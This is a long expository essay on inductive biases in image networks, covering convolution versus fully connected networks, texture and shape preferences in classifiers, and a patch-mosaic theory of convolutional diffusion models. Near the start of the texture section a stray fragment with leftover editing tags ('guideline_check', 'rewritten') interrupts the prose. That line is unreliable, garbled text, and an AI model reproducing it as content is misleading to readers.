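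The convolutional network reached about 72% accuracy, and an ordinary fully connected network reached between 55% and 57.5%. A convolutional network rewritten as a fully connected one before training reached 62.5%. One rewritten after about 20 epochs did slightly better than the convolutional network it came from. The convolutional restrictions therefore helped mostly at the beginning, by steering training into a good region of the weight space, and the network could do without them after that.

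In the freed networks, weights outside the original patches never made up more than 8% of the total, measured by the overall size of the weights, compared with about 97% in the ordinary fully connected network. These new weights formed faint silhouettes of objects, which were useless alone but raised accuracy when combined with the filters.

The 62.5% result complicates the usual distinction between architecture and starting weights. After d'Ascoli and colleagues rewrote the untrained convolutional network as a fully connected one, it had the same architecture, data and optimiser as the ordinary fully connected network. It differed only in its starting weights, which were zero outside the patches and repeated across positions. A convolutional pattern therefore helps even when it is present only in the starting weights, though keeping it for the first 20 epochs helped much more. The freed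 networks also trained with a smaller learning rate than the convolutional one, but the pattern of results was similar with a different optimiser, and with AlexNet on a 100-class set of photographs.

### Getting the structure from the data

If photographs have local structure, a network might learn to process them locally. Ordinary training doesn't achieve this on CIFAR-10, so Neyshabur used a different optimiser, β-LASSO, which pushes every weight slightly towards zero at each step and then sets those within a threshold of zero to exactly zero. The shallow fully connected network reached 85.19% accuracy with β-LASSO, compared with 78.63% under ordinary SGD and 85.86% for the locally connected version.

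The first-layer filters became local, and their weights were sparse even within a small neighbourhood, perhaps because adjacent pixels are nearly redundant. Nothing in β-LASSO refers to images, and unlike a convolutional network, it would do equally well on scrambled photographs. So the locality must have come from the photographs, with the help of an optimiser that favours few connections. This is also an inductive bias, but a much more general one than convolution.

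Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, identified which property of the data can produce such filters. They generated two classes of artificial images that differed only in how far apart two pixels could be and still tend to have similar values. A fully connected network with 100 hidden units, trained with plain SGD, learned to tell the classes apart with over 98% accuracy. About half of its units each came to respond to a single small region of the image. In larger networks, these regions covered the whole image, and the units' weights closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

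They then replaced the images with blurrier ones that had the same correlations between pairs of pixels but no sharp edges. The network did almost as well, but none of its units became local. Sharp edges involve relations among more than two pixels at once, and these relations had made the filters local.

So data can produce both locality and an approximate form of sharing without help from the architecture. But Ingrosso and Goldt acknowledge that this does not happen when fully connected networks learn ordinary image classification. They trained their own network on a new image at every step, and they expect that a network needs a great many examples to learn such relations. For networks trained in the usual way on a fixed set of photographs, the architecture remains the best explanation of why convolutional networks do better.

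### Learning from a single image

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, trained networks to reproduce a single picture of a handwritten 7. A network could do this perfectly by copying any input it received (the identity function) or by always drawing that 7 (a constant function). They then tested the networks on images of other digits, clothes and geometric patterns to see which function each had learned.

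Fully connected networks never learned to copy the input image. In a single-layer network, SGD only changes the response to the part of an image that resembles the training picture, a 7. The rest passes through the random starting weights and comes out as noise. Deeper fully connected networks tended to output the 7 whatever the input.

Convolutional networks with up to about five layers copied nearly everything correctly, apart from some errors at the borders. Networks with 20 layers output the 7 for every input, and those with depths in between produced something like the outlines of the input.

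Comparing the number of weights with the number of constraints shows why a single convolutional layer learns to copy. The training image has 28 by 28 pixels, so it provides 784 patches, one around each pixel, while a filter of 5 by 5 pixels has only 25 weights. If the patches are varied enough, the only filter that produces the correct output for all of them is the one that copies the centre pixel. A fully connected layer has the same 784 constraints but 614,656 weights, which leaves nearly all of its behaviour on other images undetermined.

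This is a strong derivation, and the theorem behind it also implies that copying should be harder to learn with larger filters or a smaller training image. The theorem covers only one-layer networks, but Zhang and colleagues found both effects in deeper ones. As they widened the filters of a five-layer network from 5 pixels to 57, its outputs became blurrier, and eventually it produced the 7 it was trained on whatever the input.

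Depth affects what a convolutional network learns, so it is misleading to talk about "the convolutional bias" as if there were only one. The 5-layer and 20-layer networks both had small, shared filters, but they learned opposite rules. Zhang and colleagues also found that the choice of random starting weights had a large effect. Neither network's rule could have been predicted from its use of convolution alone.

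They also trained networks to copy 60,000 handwritten digits. A 10-layer fully connected network and a 20-layer convolutional network both copied new digits well. The two networks differed only on other kinds of picture, which the convolutional network copied reasonably well and the fully connected network failed to copy.

### Millions and billions of images

These experiments are several years old and used small networks and datasets. Vision transformers apply the transformer design to patches of an image. The first paper on them, in 2020, reported that they did worse than convolutional networks when data were scarce and better when data were plentiful. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) quotes that paper's conclusion that "large scale training trumps inductive biases".

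Bachmann and colleagues tested this idea on fully connected networks, which have no built-in structure suited to images. Without extra data, their best network reached 75.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 31.7% on ImageNet. ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, reached 93.2% and 69.7%. They then trained larger fully connected networks on about 12 million labelled photographs and adapted them to each task. When they also averaged predictions over 100 random crops of each test image, accuracy rose to 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and 51.5% on ImageNet.

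A fully connected network can therefore learn to classify small photographs very well. But convolution may still help on small photographs, because ResNet18 was trained without the 12 million extra photographs. Even without them, ResNet18 stayed well ahead on ImageNet.

The fully connected networks also depended heavily on data augmentation, which means training on flipped, cropped and blended copies of the images. Without augmentation, a network trained on all 12 million photographs reached only 69.9% on CIFAR-10, less than a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone with augmentation. A network can learn from cropped copies that an object keeps its label when it moves. Bachmann and colleagues describe augmentation as an indirect inductive bias, and they found that it made the learned features more local. By augmenting the data, the researchers supplied some of the bias that convolution builds into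 the architecture.

The missing structure also changed the best way to use extra computing. Earlier work on transformers trained on text had found that the number of weights and the number of examples should grow at the same rate, so 100 times the computing is best used on about 10 times as many of each. With the same increase, the fully connected networks did best with about 5 times as many weights and 20 times as many examples.

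In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks called NFNets as extensively as only transformers had been trained before. They used about 4 billion labelled images and then adapted the networks to ImageNet. The best one reached 90.4% accuracy after roughly 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips. Published vision transformers had reached between 90.2% and 90.45%, and Smith and colleagues estimate that they took 120,000 to 280,000 core-hours on the same chips. They concluded that computing and data matter most for any sensibly designed network.

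This result counts against the idea that transformers overtook convolutional networks because they had less built-in structure. It equally counts against convolution as an explanation of why the best image classifiers work, since transformers do just as well without it. However, vision transformers keep some of convolution's structure. They cut the image into patches and process each patch with the same weights, which is a coarse form of locality and weight sharing. An early method for training them on less data also trained them to imitate a convolutional network, which could have given them some of its inductive bias.

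Later work has found the same convergence with a different measure. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) compares the internal activity of networks with activity in the visual parts of the brain. With little training data, a convolutional network modelled on the brain matched it well, while vision transformers lagged behind. The gap narrowed with more training, and some transformers eventually matched the brain better than the convolutional network did. Here too, architecture mattered most when data were scarce, although a match with the brain is not the same as accuracy.

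Networks can also learn equivariance through training. According to *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022), more data, larger models and better training methods all increased the equivariance of image classifiers more than an architectural change designed to increase it. But the learned equivariance was weaker on test images than on training images, and weaker still on unusual images. Built-in equivariance may therefore still be useful when new inputs differ a lot from the training data.

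Scale does not always remove the advantage of built-in structure. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained transformers to predict how rigid objects move and collide. With data augmentation and enough passes through the data, ordinary transformers caught up with equivariant ones trained on the same small number of examples. But the equivariant transformers were better at every fixed amount of compute tested. This may be partly because physical laws obey their symmetries exactly, unlike photographs, in which the sky is usually at the top.

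### Saving data and making learning possible

A built-in structure can let a network reach a given accuracy with fewer examples, or learn something it could not otherwise learn with any realistic amount of data and computing. The results of Bachmann and colleagues suggest that, for photographs, convolution mostly reduces the number of examples needed.

Weight sharing is the clearest case of an architectural bias that reduces the number of examples a network needs. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, analysed student networks that learn to reproduce the outputs of a small convolutional network, the teacher. One student shared its filters across positions and the other did not. If the inputs at different positions are unrelated and both students start from matching weights, they learn the same thing through exactly the same stages,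 but the student without sharing needs *P* times as many examples, where *P* is the number of positions.

Neighbouring parts of real photographs are correlated, and Mori and Weber found that such correlations shrink the advantage of weight sharing and can reverse it. With noisy labels and the same learning rate for both students, the unshared student ended with the lower error. When they tuned each student's learning rate to the length of training, the unshared student was better early on and the shared one later. Sharing therefore saves data only under certain conditions, which need to be stated.

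Locality can reduce the number of training examples needed by far more. Test error often falls as a power of the number of examples. With an exponent of one half, halving the error takes 4 times as many examples, but with an exponent of one tenth it takes 1,024 times as many. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) showed that infinitely wide convolutional networks avoid the steep growth in examples that large inputs usually require, provided that the function to be learned is local. Mori and Weber report that in earlier work Favero and colleagues traced the exponent to locality and found that weight sharing did not affect it. This fits Neyshabur's experiments, in which losing locality caused most of the drop in performance.

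*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) proves that on certain tasks a convolutional network needs only a fixed number of examples, while the number that a fully connected network needs under gradient descent grows as the square of the input size. Convolutional networks can also have a computational advantage. Malach (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, constructs problems that convolutional networks can solve efficiently with gradient descent but that are hard for any fully connected network of reasonable size. This advantage comes from locality. These problems were designed for the proof, and photographs may not be like them.

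*Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (Liang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to explaining what happens with real images. Gradient descent cannot settle where the training error curves too sharply, because each step would overshoot. This limit on curvature depends on the step size and rules out some of the functions that fit the training data. In a fully connected network, it does little to prevent memorising. If the inputs are spread over a high-dimensional sphere, the network can use units that each respond to only one training image, and the limit barely restricts units that respond so rarely.

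A unit with a small filter receives patches from every image, and it is much harder to find a unit that responds to only one patch. Liang and colleagues prove that the gap between training and test error then shrinks as the number of examples grows. Their bound falls roughly as the inverse sixth root of that number, so halving it takes about 64 times as many examples. The proof also works without weight sharing.

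They also identify when locality should fail, which makes this a better explanation than most. If patches are easy to isolate from one another, a network with small filters can memorise its training data just as a fully connected one can. They found that patches in CIFAR-10 are tightly clustered and hard to isolate, so locality should help on that dataset. The proofs cover only two-layer networks. The explanation also gives the optimiser and the data as much of a role as the architecture.

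The same structure can also make an easy problem nearly impossible. In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024) placed two classes of points on two circles, one inside the other, on a plane in a high-dimensional space, and added random noise in all the other directions. A simple fully connected network learned to separate the circles however the plane was tilted. ResNet18, which is far larger, seldom did when the tilt was random. It succeeded when the untrained network was already sensitive to both directions of the plane. When the untrained network was not sensitive to one of them, the trained network used the noise to fit the training points and failed on new ones.

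## Texture and shape preferences in image classifiers

A photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur. A network could learn to recognise cats by either one, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs would not show which it used.

text's absence of any, so none needs fixing.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Before 2018, most researchers thought that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) argued that these networks mostly recognise textures instead. The small size of their filters is a weak explanation for this preference. A filter that covers a few pixels seems better suited to fur than to outlines, but units in deeper layers respond to larger areas of the image, so the layout of a deep convolutional network does not prevent it from recognising an outline.

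### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues tested classifiers on cue-conflict images, in which the shape and the texture belong to different categories. They made these images by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classified an ordinary picture of a cat as a tabby with 71% confidence. When they filled the cat's outline with elephant skin, the network classified it as an Indian elephant with 64% confidence, and its next two predictions were a lemur and a black swan.

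"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture; increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness" tested people and networks on 1,280 images that each combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The images covered 16 categories, including bears, bottles and clocks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. The scores for three other convolutional networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

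Geirhos and colleagues then gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting. This preserved most outlines, but texture no longer helped predict the label. After training on the restyled images, ResNet-50 classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time.

The architecture was the same in both cases, so it cannot by itself produce a preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the bias came from the training data and was "not by design". The starting weights don't explain the reversal either, because they came from earlier training on ordinary ImageNet, which should have favoured texture.

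The architecture could still be partly responsible for the preference for texture. In the restyled images only shape predicts the label, so any network that can learn shapes should end up using them. In ordinary photographs shape and texture both predict the label, so something else, possibly the architecture, must determine which one the network favours. A similar network trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs, also favoured texture, so the preference isn't peculiar to ImageNet.

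### What tips the balance

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) tested whether networks learn texture labels faster than shape labels, as they should if convolution made textures easier to learn. It used figures that the psychologist David Navon devised in the 1970s, in which small copies of one letter (the texture) form the outline of a different letter (the shape). AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples to learn the large letter.

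They then trained networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs, varied the architecture, the training objective and the data augmentation separately, and measured the share of shape choices on the cue-conflict images:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Local attention instead of convolution in ResNet-50 | 23.2% | 20.2% |
| ResNet-50 instead of AlexNet | 29.8% | 21.9% |
| ResNet-50 learns to tell how far an image has been rotated, instead of its label | 21.9% | 32.3% |
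| ResNet-50 sees the centre of each photograph instead of random crops | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| ResNet-50 sees larger crops with distorted colours, blur and noise, and trains for longer | 19.5% | 62.2% |

Data augmentation had the largest effect on whether classifiers preferred texture or shape. Standard training uses random crops, some of which cover as little as 8% of the photograph. A crop that small often cuts off an animal's outline but still contains plenty of fur, so it encourages the classifier to rely on texture. Blur and noise have the opposite effect because they damage fine texture more than outlines.

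Augmentation also accounted for some of the apparent effect of the training objective. The share of shape choices was 37.0% with SimCLR, a method that trains a network to match differently altered copies of the same photograph, and 40.4% for a network trained on ordinary labels with the same alterations.

Replacing convolution with attention, the most direct intervention test here, hardly changed the preference for texture. Hermann and colleagues also found plenty of information about shape inside networks that favoured texture. From the activity of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a simple classifier could identify the shape in a cue-conflict image about 78% of the time and the texture about 66% of the time. Accuracy for shape fell in the fully connected layers that followed, so AlexNet, at least, lost some of the shape information that its convolutional layers had kept.

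As shape choices increased, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Texture is a useful feature for classifying those photographs, so a network that relies on it isn't making a mistake.

### Removing one feature at a time

The cue-conflict method measures which feature a classifier follows when two features indicate different classes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid mainly disrupts the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up smaller parts, such as a head or a wheel. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale.

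These are the shares of the original accuracy that remained:

| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |

A network that recognised only textures should do well on shuffled images, because each piece keeps its texture. ResNet-50 with basic training did very badly on the 6-by-6 shuffle and lost much less accuracy when the texture was smoothed. Burgert and colleagues concluded that it relied mainly on local shape, meaning the form of small parts.

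Even this reliance varied with training when the architecture stayed the same. With a modern training recipe that included stronger augmentation and a longer schedule, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy instead of 28%, about as much as the vision transformer. Part of the gain may come from training on similarly altered images, since some modern augmentations also break up or hide parts of the image.

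Architecture may still make some difference. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two other convolutional designs, kept only 24% and 22% of their accuracy on the 6-by-6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the networks' architecture or limited capacity could explain this, but they did not vary architecture and training independently.

Among ResNet-50 networks given the same basic training but different data, those trained on everyday photographs depended most on local shape. Those trained on medical images generally depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. The dependence on texture makes sense because a field or a housing estate seen from above is largely a repeating pattern.

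### Why the measurements disagree

Suppose a network can recognise a cat equally well from its fur or its outline. Removing either one barely lowers its accuracy, because it can still use the other. But if an image combines a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, the network might classify it by the skin every time. It would then have a strong preference for texture without relying on it much.

The cue-conflict images may also make texture too prominent. Burgert and colleagues point out that style transfer fills the background as well as the object with the texture, so it covers far more of the image than in a normal photograph. Style transfer also carries over colours and pieces of outline from the texture image. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have nudged them towards shape.

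The disagreement is partly about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues counted any pattern with roughly the same statistics everywhere as a texture, so their "bottle texture" was a picture of many bottles side by side. Burgert and colleagues used the word for fine surface detail and repetitive patterns. A network that detects small bottle-shaped patches could count as using texture in the first study and local shape in the second.

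The scoring can also mislead. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape score as one that gets 80% and 20% right. The score can therefore rise when a network gets worse at textures, even if it gets no better at shapes.

Kim and colleagues also asked people to identify the shapes and textures in the original cue-conflict images. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, people's answers scored 0.73 for shape but 0.29 for texture. If people often can't identify the textures, their 95.9% shape score partly reflects that difficulty.

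Kim and colleagues built a replacement test with separate images for shape and texture, from categories that people can easily recognise by one or the other, such as hourglasses and strawberries. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the cue-conflict images and 0.49 on the new test, where 0.5 means no preference. However, the new test measures how well a network uses each feature when that feature is clear and doesn't conflict with the other, so it doesn't refute the finding that networks favour texture when the two conflict.

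A high shape score on the cue-conflict test doesn't guarantee that a network recognises whole shapes. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, generated pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square pieces form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network scores only if it classifies both pictures correctly. Training on restyled images greatly raised networks' shape scores on the cue-conflict test but made little or no difference to their scores on these pairs.

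A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 24% on the anagrams, while one trained on images paired with text scored 78%. The two models had the same basic design and similar ImageNet accuracy, so here too training made a very large difference.

However, Doshi and colleagues also found a case where architecture clearly matters. BagNets are convolutional networks in which each unit receives information from a patch at most 33 pixels wide. They scored between 1% and 6%, close to chance, because a network that cannot relate distant parts of an image cannot recognise how those parts are arranged. ResNet-50 doesn't have this restriction but still scored only 17%, so being able to combine distant parts is not enough to score well.

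### Learning shape from an event camera

An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking full pictures, so its output emphasises edges. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, used this data to make ordinary image classifiers rely more on shape. Their "teacher" network learned from event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs shown on a monitor. A "student" network then learned from the original photographs, both to predict the correct labels and to imitate the probabilities that the teacher gave for the matching recordings.

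ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, increased its share of shape choices from 21.2% to 37.5%. When the student learned from the teacher alone, the share reached 48.7%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.9% to 53.5%. Imitating a teacher trained on ordinary photographs left the shape share at 21.4%, so the shift came from what the teacher had learned, not from imitation itself.

Kihara and colleagues report the same shift towards shape in other convolutional networks, including VGG-16 and ConvNeXt-Base. In all five architectures they tested, shuffling small pieces of the image hurt the event-trained students more than ordinary networks, which suggests that the students relied more on how the pieces fit together. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape when image classifiers were trained with guidance from language.

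The exceptions in the event-camera study concern a different benefit, resistance to tiny, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels. Event training improved this resistance in 19 of 30 combinations of network, attack and attack strength. Ten of the 11 failures were in the two largest networks, ConvNeXt-Base and RepLKNet31B. The students with mixed training also lost between 3 and 13 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. Kihara and colleagues did not test transformers.

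Their comparisons also show that a network can get a high cue-conflict score without being better at recognising shapes in general. A ResNet-34 trained to resist misleading pixel changes had the highest shape share, 57.2%, but it recognised only 21.3% of a large set of sketches, compared with 23.7% for the ordinary network and 28.1% for the event-trained student.

Training data and augmentation affect a classifier's preference for texture or shape much more than convolution does. Changing them can raise one architecture's shape choices from about 20% to more than 60%. Replacing convolution with attention lowered shape choices by 3 percentage points, whereas an increase would be expected if convolution made networks prefer texture. Convolutional designs also differ from one another, but by less, and researchers have not fully separated these differences from the effects of training and capacity.

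Convolutional networks with the standard training of 2018 usually classified by texture when style transfer combined one object's shape with another's texture. This doesn't show that they recognised ordinary objects mainly by texture, and the shuffling experiments suggest that many relied more on the shape of small parts. Small filters alone don't explain that reliance, because ResNet-50 depends on small parts much less after modern training, although its filters are the same size.

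## New images from convolutional diffusion models

A diffusion model outputs a whole image, which researchers can compare pixel by pixel with the prediction of a theory of its architecture. Classifiers are harder to study this way because they output only a label or a few probabilities, which contain little information about how the network reached them. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, made the pixel-by-pixel comparison for small networks. They used the training images and two properties of convolution, locality and equivariance, to predict individual images that the networks generate. Other researchers have since argued that the locality comes from the images and not from the convolution.

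### From noise to an image

During training, a diffusion model sees images with varying amounts of noise. To make a noisy image, one shrinks the pixel values of a training image towards zero and adds a random number to each:

noisy image = √*a* × training image + √(1 − *a*) × noise

When *a* is 1 the image is intact, and when *a* is 0 only noise remains. The network predicts the noise from the noisy image and the noise level, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to make this prediction as accurate as possible. The network could equally well predict the clean image, because one can calculate the clean image from the noise and vice versa.

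To generate an image, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps. At each step, the network's prediction gives an estimate of the score, the direction in which the noisy image would become more probable at that noise level. The model then moves all the pixels slightly in that direction and undoes some of the shrinking. Kamb and Ganguli used a version that adds no fresh noise between steps, so the same starting noise always leads to the same image.

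The puzzle is that a network that learned its task perfectly could only reproduce its training images. For a finite training set x₁, x₂, …, one can write down the score that minimises the training error exactly. At a noisy image y, it is

s(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ(y) · (√*a* · xᵢ − y) / (1 − *a*)

where the weights wᵢ(y) add up to 1 and are proportional to exp(−‖y − √*a* · xᵢ‖² / 2(1 − *a*)). Each training image pulls y towards a shrunken copy of itself, and the weight is the probability that y is a noisy version of that training image. The closer y is to one of them, the harder that one pulls.

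Suppose there are two training images of four pixels, one all black and one all white, with −1 for black and +1 for white. Partway through, the noisy image has pixel values 0.3, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. If we ignore the shrinking, its squared distance is 3.1 from the white image and 5.5 from the black one. When the noise has variance 1, the white image gets 77% of the weight. With the same pixel values and a noise variance of 0.1, it would get more than 99.999%. As the noise falls, the noisy image also moves closer to white, which further increases the white image's weight. All four pixels end up white, including the second, which was slightly closer to black. Every other starting noise also ends at one of the two training images.

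Classifiers don't have this problem, since they can fit every training label and still do well on new photographs. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) say that a good image generator needs both novelty, meaning that its images aren't copies of the training data, and fidelity, meaning that they resemble the kind of data it was trained on. Neither is enough alone, since pure noise is novel and copies have high fidelity. Real diffusion models achieve both, so they must fall short of the ideal score in some helpful way.

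### Mosaics of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli proposed that convolution prevents the network from learning the ideal score. They defined two constraints on the network's output M(y) for a noisy image y. Locality means that the output at each pixel *p* depends only on the pixels of y in a fixed neighbourhood of *p*. Equivariance means that M(Uy) = U M(y) for every shift U, so shifting the noisy image shifts the output by the same amount. They then derived the function closest to the ideal score, in squared error, among all functions that satisfy one or both constraints.

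A local function has to give the same answer for every noisy image that has the same patch around *p*. To minimise squared error, that answer must be the average of the ideal score at *p* over all those images, weighted by how probable they are. The average turns out to be the score of a simpler problem, in which the data are patches instead of whole images. The solution therefore has the same form as the ideal score:

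M(y)ₚ = Σ w(z) · (√*a* · z₀ − yₚ) / (1 − *a*)

The sum now runs over training patches z, and z₀ is the centre pixel of z. The weight w(z) depends only on how close z is to the patch around *p*.

With locality alone, the sum includes only training patches from the same position as *p*. Adding equivariance brings in patches from every position, because the function can no longer use the pixel's location. With equivariance alone, the solution is the ideal score for a training set that contains every shifted copy of every image.

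In the four-pixel example, suppose that the neighbourhood is a single pixel. Each pixel then moves towards black or white according to its own value, so the starting values above lead to white, black, white, white. Each of the four pixels has two possible outcomes, which gives 2⁴ = 16 images, 14 of them new. To see what equivariance adds, we can take a different training set, a single row of one white pixel and three black ones, and let shifted pixels wrap around from one end to the other. These are the numbers of different images that each model can generate:

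| Constraint | Training on all black and all white | Training on one white and three black pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None (the ideal score) | 2 | 1 |
| Equivariance only | 2 | 4 |
| Locality only | 16 | 1 |
| Both | 16 | 16 |

Larger neighbourhoods overlap, so pixels can no longer be chosen independently. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process converges, every pixel in the final image equals the centre pixel of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. If the training set is one all-black image and one all-white image, and neighbourhoods are 3 by 3 pixels, each pixel must have the majority colour of its own patch. A lone white pixel on a black background is impossible, because eight of the nine pixels in its patch are black, but a straight border between a black region and a white one is allowed. The number of permitted images still grows exponentially with image size.

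With real training images, the generated image is a mosaic in which each small area resembles part of some training image, but different areas can come from different images. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) derives the same kind of formula for networks that reconstruct an image from noisy or incomplete measurements. Each reconstructed pixel is again a weighted average of training pixels, and as the noise disappears it becomes the centre pixel of the best-matching training patch.

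This derivation is strong because new images follow from locality by an exact calculation. But it concerns the best function that satisfies the constraints, which training might not find.

### How well the theory predicts real networks

Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network on small images. One was an eight-layer ResNet, in which each output can depend on at most 17 by 17 pixels. The other was a U-Net, which processes the image at several resolutions, so each output can depend on the whole picture. They gave the formula and each network the same 100 starting noise samples and compared the resulting images using r², which is 1 for a perfect match.

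These are the median values of r², with the ideal score for comparison:

| Training images | ResNet, patch formula | ResNet, ideal score | U-Net, patch formula | U-Net, ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

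The U-Net result for faces uses locality alone, and the others use both constraints. The networks took 150 steps to remove the noise, and the formula took 20. When the networks also took 20, the agreement for the ResNet fell to between 0.90 and 0.94. Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for the difference.

The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on pictures of clothes sometimes generate trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula often produces the same faulty garment from the same noise. In the last stages of generation, the neighbourhoods are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image can turn into a trouser leg even if there are already two legs elsewhere. The formula was derived without reference to these errors, so reproducing them is a strong result on the new prediction test.

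Changing the architecture also has some of the expected effects. Convolutional networks usually treat everything outside the image as zeros, so a unit near the border can detect its position. Kamb and Ganguli's formula accounts for this by restricting corner patches to corner patches and edge patches to matching edges. They also trained ResNets in which the image wraps around, which removes the border. The ResNet trained on digits then generated something more like a texture of pen strokes, and so did the formula. Adding equivariance to locality raised the formula's match with this network from 0.36 to 0.77.

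Faces show the opposite effect. Eyes and mouths are in nearly the same place in every CelebA picture, so a pixel's position is useful information. The U-Net can infer position from the distant border, and the formula with locality alone describes its output better than the one that adds equivariance. The ResNet's receptive field is too small to reach the border from the middle of the image, and it generates less orderly faces, which fit the formula with both constraints.

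Many diffusion models include attention layers, which connect distant parts of the image directly. For a U-Net with attention, trained on CIFAR-10, the formula's images matched the network's with a median r² of about 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal score. Most commonly, the network seemed to form a recognisable object from part of the formula's mosaic and smooth the background. In other cases, the two images had little visible resemblance. Locality and equivariance therefore explain part of what such a network generates, but not much of what makes its images coherent.

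### Who sets the size of the neighbourhood?

The formula requires a neighbourhood size for each noise level, which Kamb and Ganguli inferred from the trained networks. At every step, they compared the network's noise prediction with the formula's predictions for different neighbourhood sizes, and chose the size that matched best. The best size starts large and shrinks to 3 by 3 pixels by the last step.

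This calibration adjusts too few numbers to explain the agreement. It fixes about one number per step, and the formula then predicts all 3,072 numbers in each colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. A wrong theory with so few adjustable numbers would be unlikely to predict details such as the position of the third trouser leg.

The calibration weakens the claim that the architecture is responsible. The U-Net's connections span the whole image, yet in the final steps it behaves as if it used only nine pixels, which nothing in its layout requires. The ResNet's layout limits the neighbourhood to 17 by 17 pixels, but doesn't explain why it shrinks either. Kamb and Ganguli acknowledge that they have "no a-priori method for predicting the scales", and suggest that a network may use the largest neighbourhood for which it can represent the patches efficiently. As an explanation by architecture, the theory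 only partly passes the independent description test, because we can read the equivariance off the layout but have to measure most of the locality in the trained network's behaviour.

In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) calculated the neighbourhoods from the training images alone. They started from the Wiener filter, the best denoiser among those that add up the input pixels with fixed weights. It depends only on how strongly each pair of pixels varies together across the training set.

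Suppose two pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. If the noise also has variance 1, the filter estimates the clean value of the first pixel by multiplying the first noisy pixel by 0.37 and the second by 0.28, then adding the results. The second pixel gets nearly as much weight because it contains independent evidence about the first. When the noise variance is only 0.01, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04, because the first pixel is already reliable. If the two pixels were uncorrelated, the second would get no weight at any noise level.

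In ordinary photographs, nearby pixels are strongly correlated and distant ones much less so. The filter therefore relies on a neighbourhood around each pixel, which shrinks as the noise falls, as it does in trained networks. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) proves, without reference to a neural network, that the best denoiser is local for idealised data that are Gaussian, have the same statistics at every position and vary less at higher frequencies according to a power law.

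For images with many pixels, one can describe the filter by patterns of variation across the whole image instead of by pairs of pixels. The filter keeps a fraction λ²/(λ² + σ²) of the input along each pattern, where λ² is the variance of the training images along that pattern and σ² is the noise variance. It keeps 90% of a pattern with nine times the noise variance and 10% of a pattern with a ninth of the noise variance. In diverse photographs, the patterns with the most variance are broad, smooth changes in brightness and colour.

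### The evidence for the data

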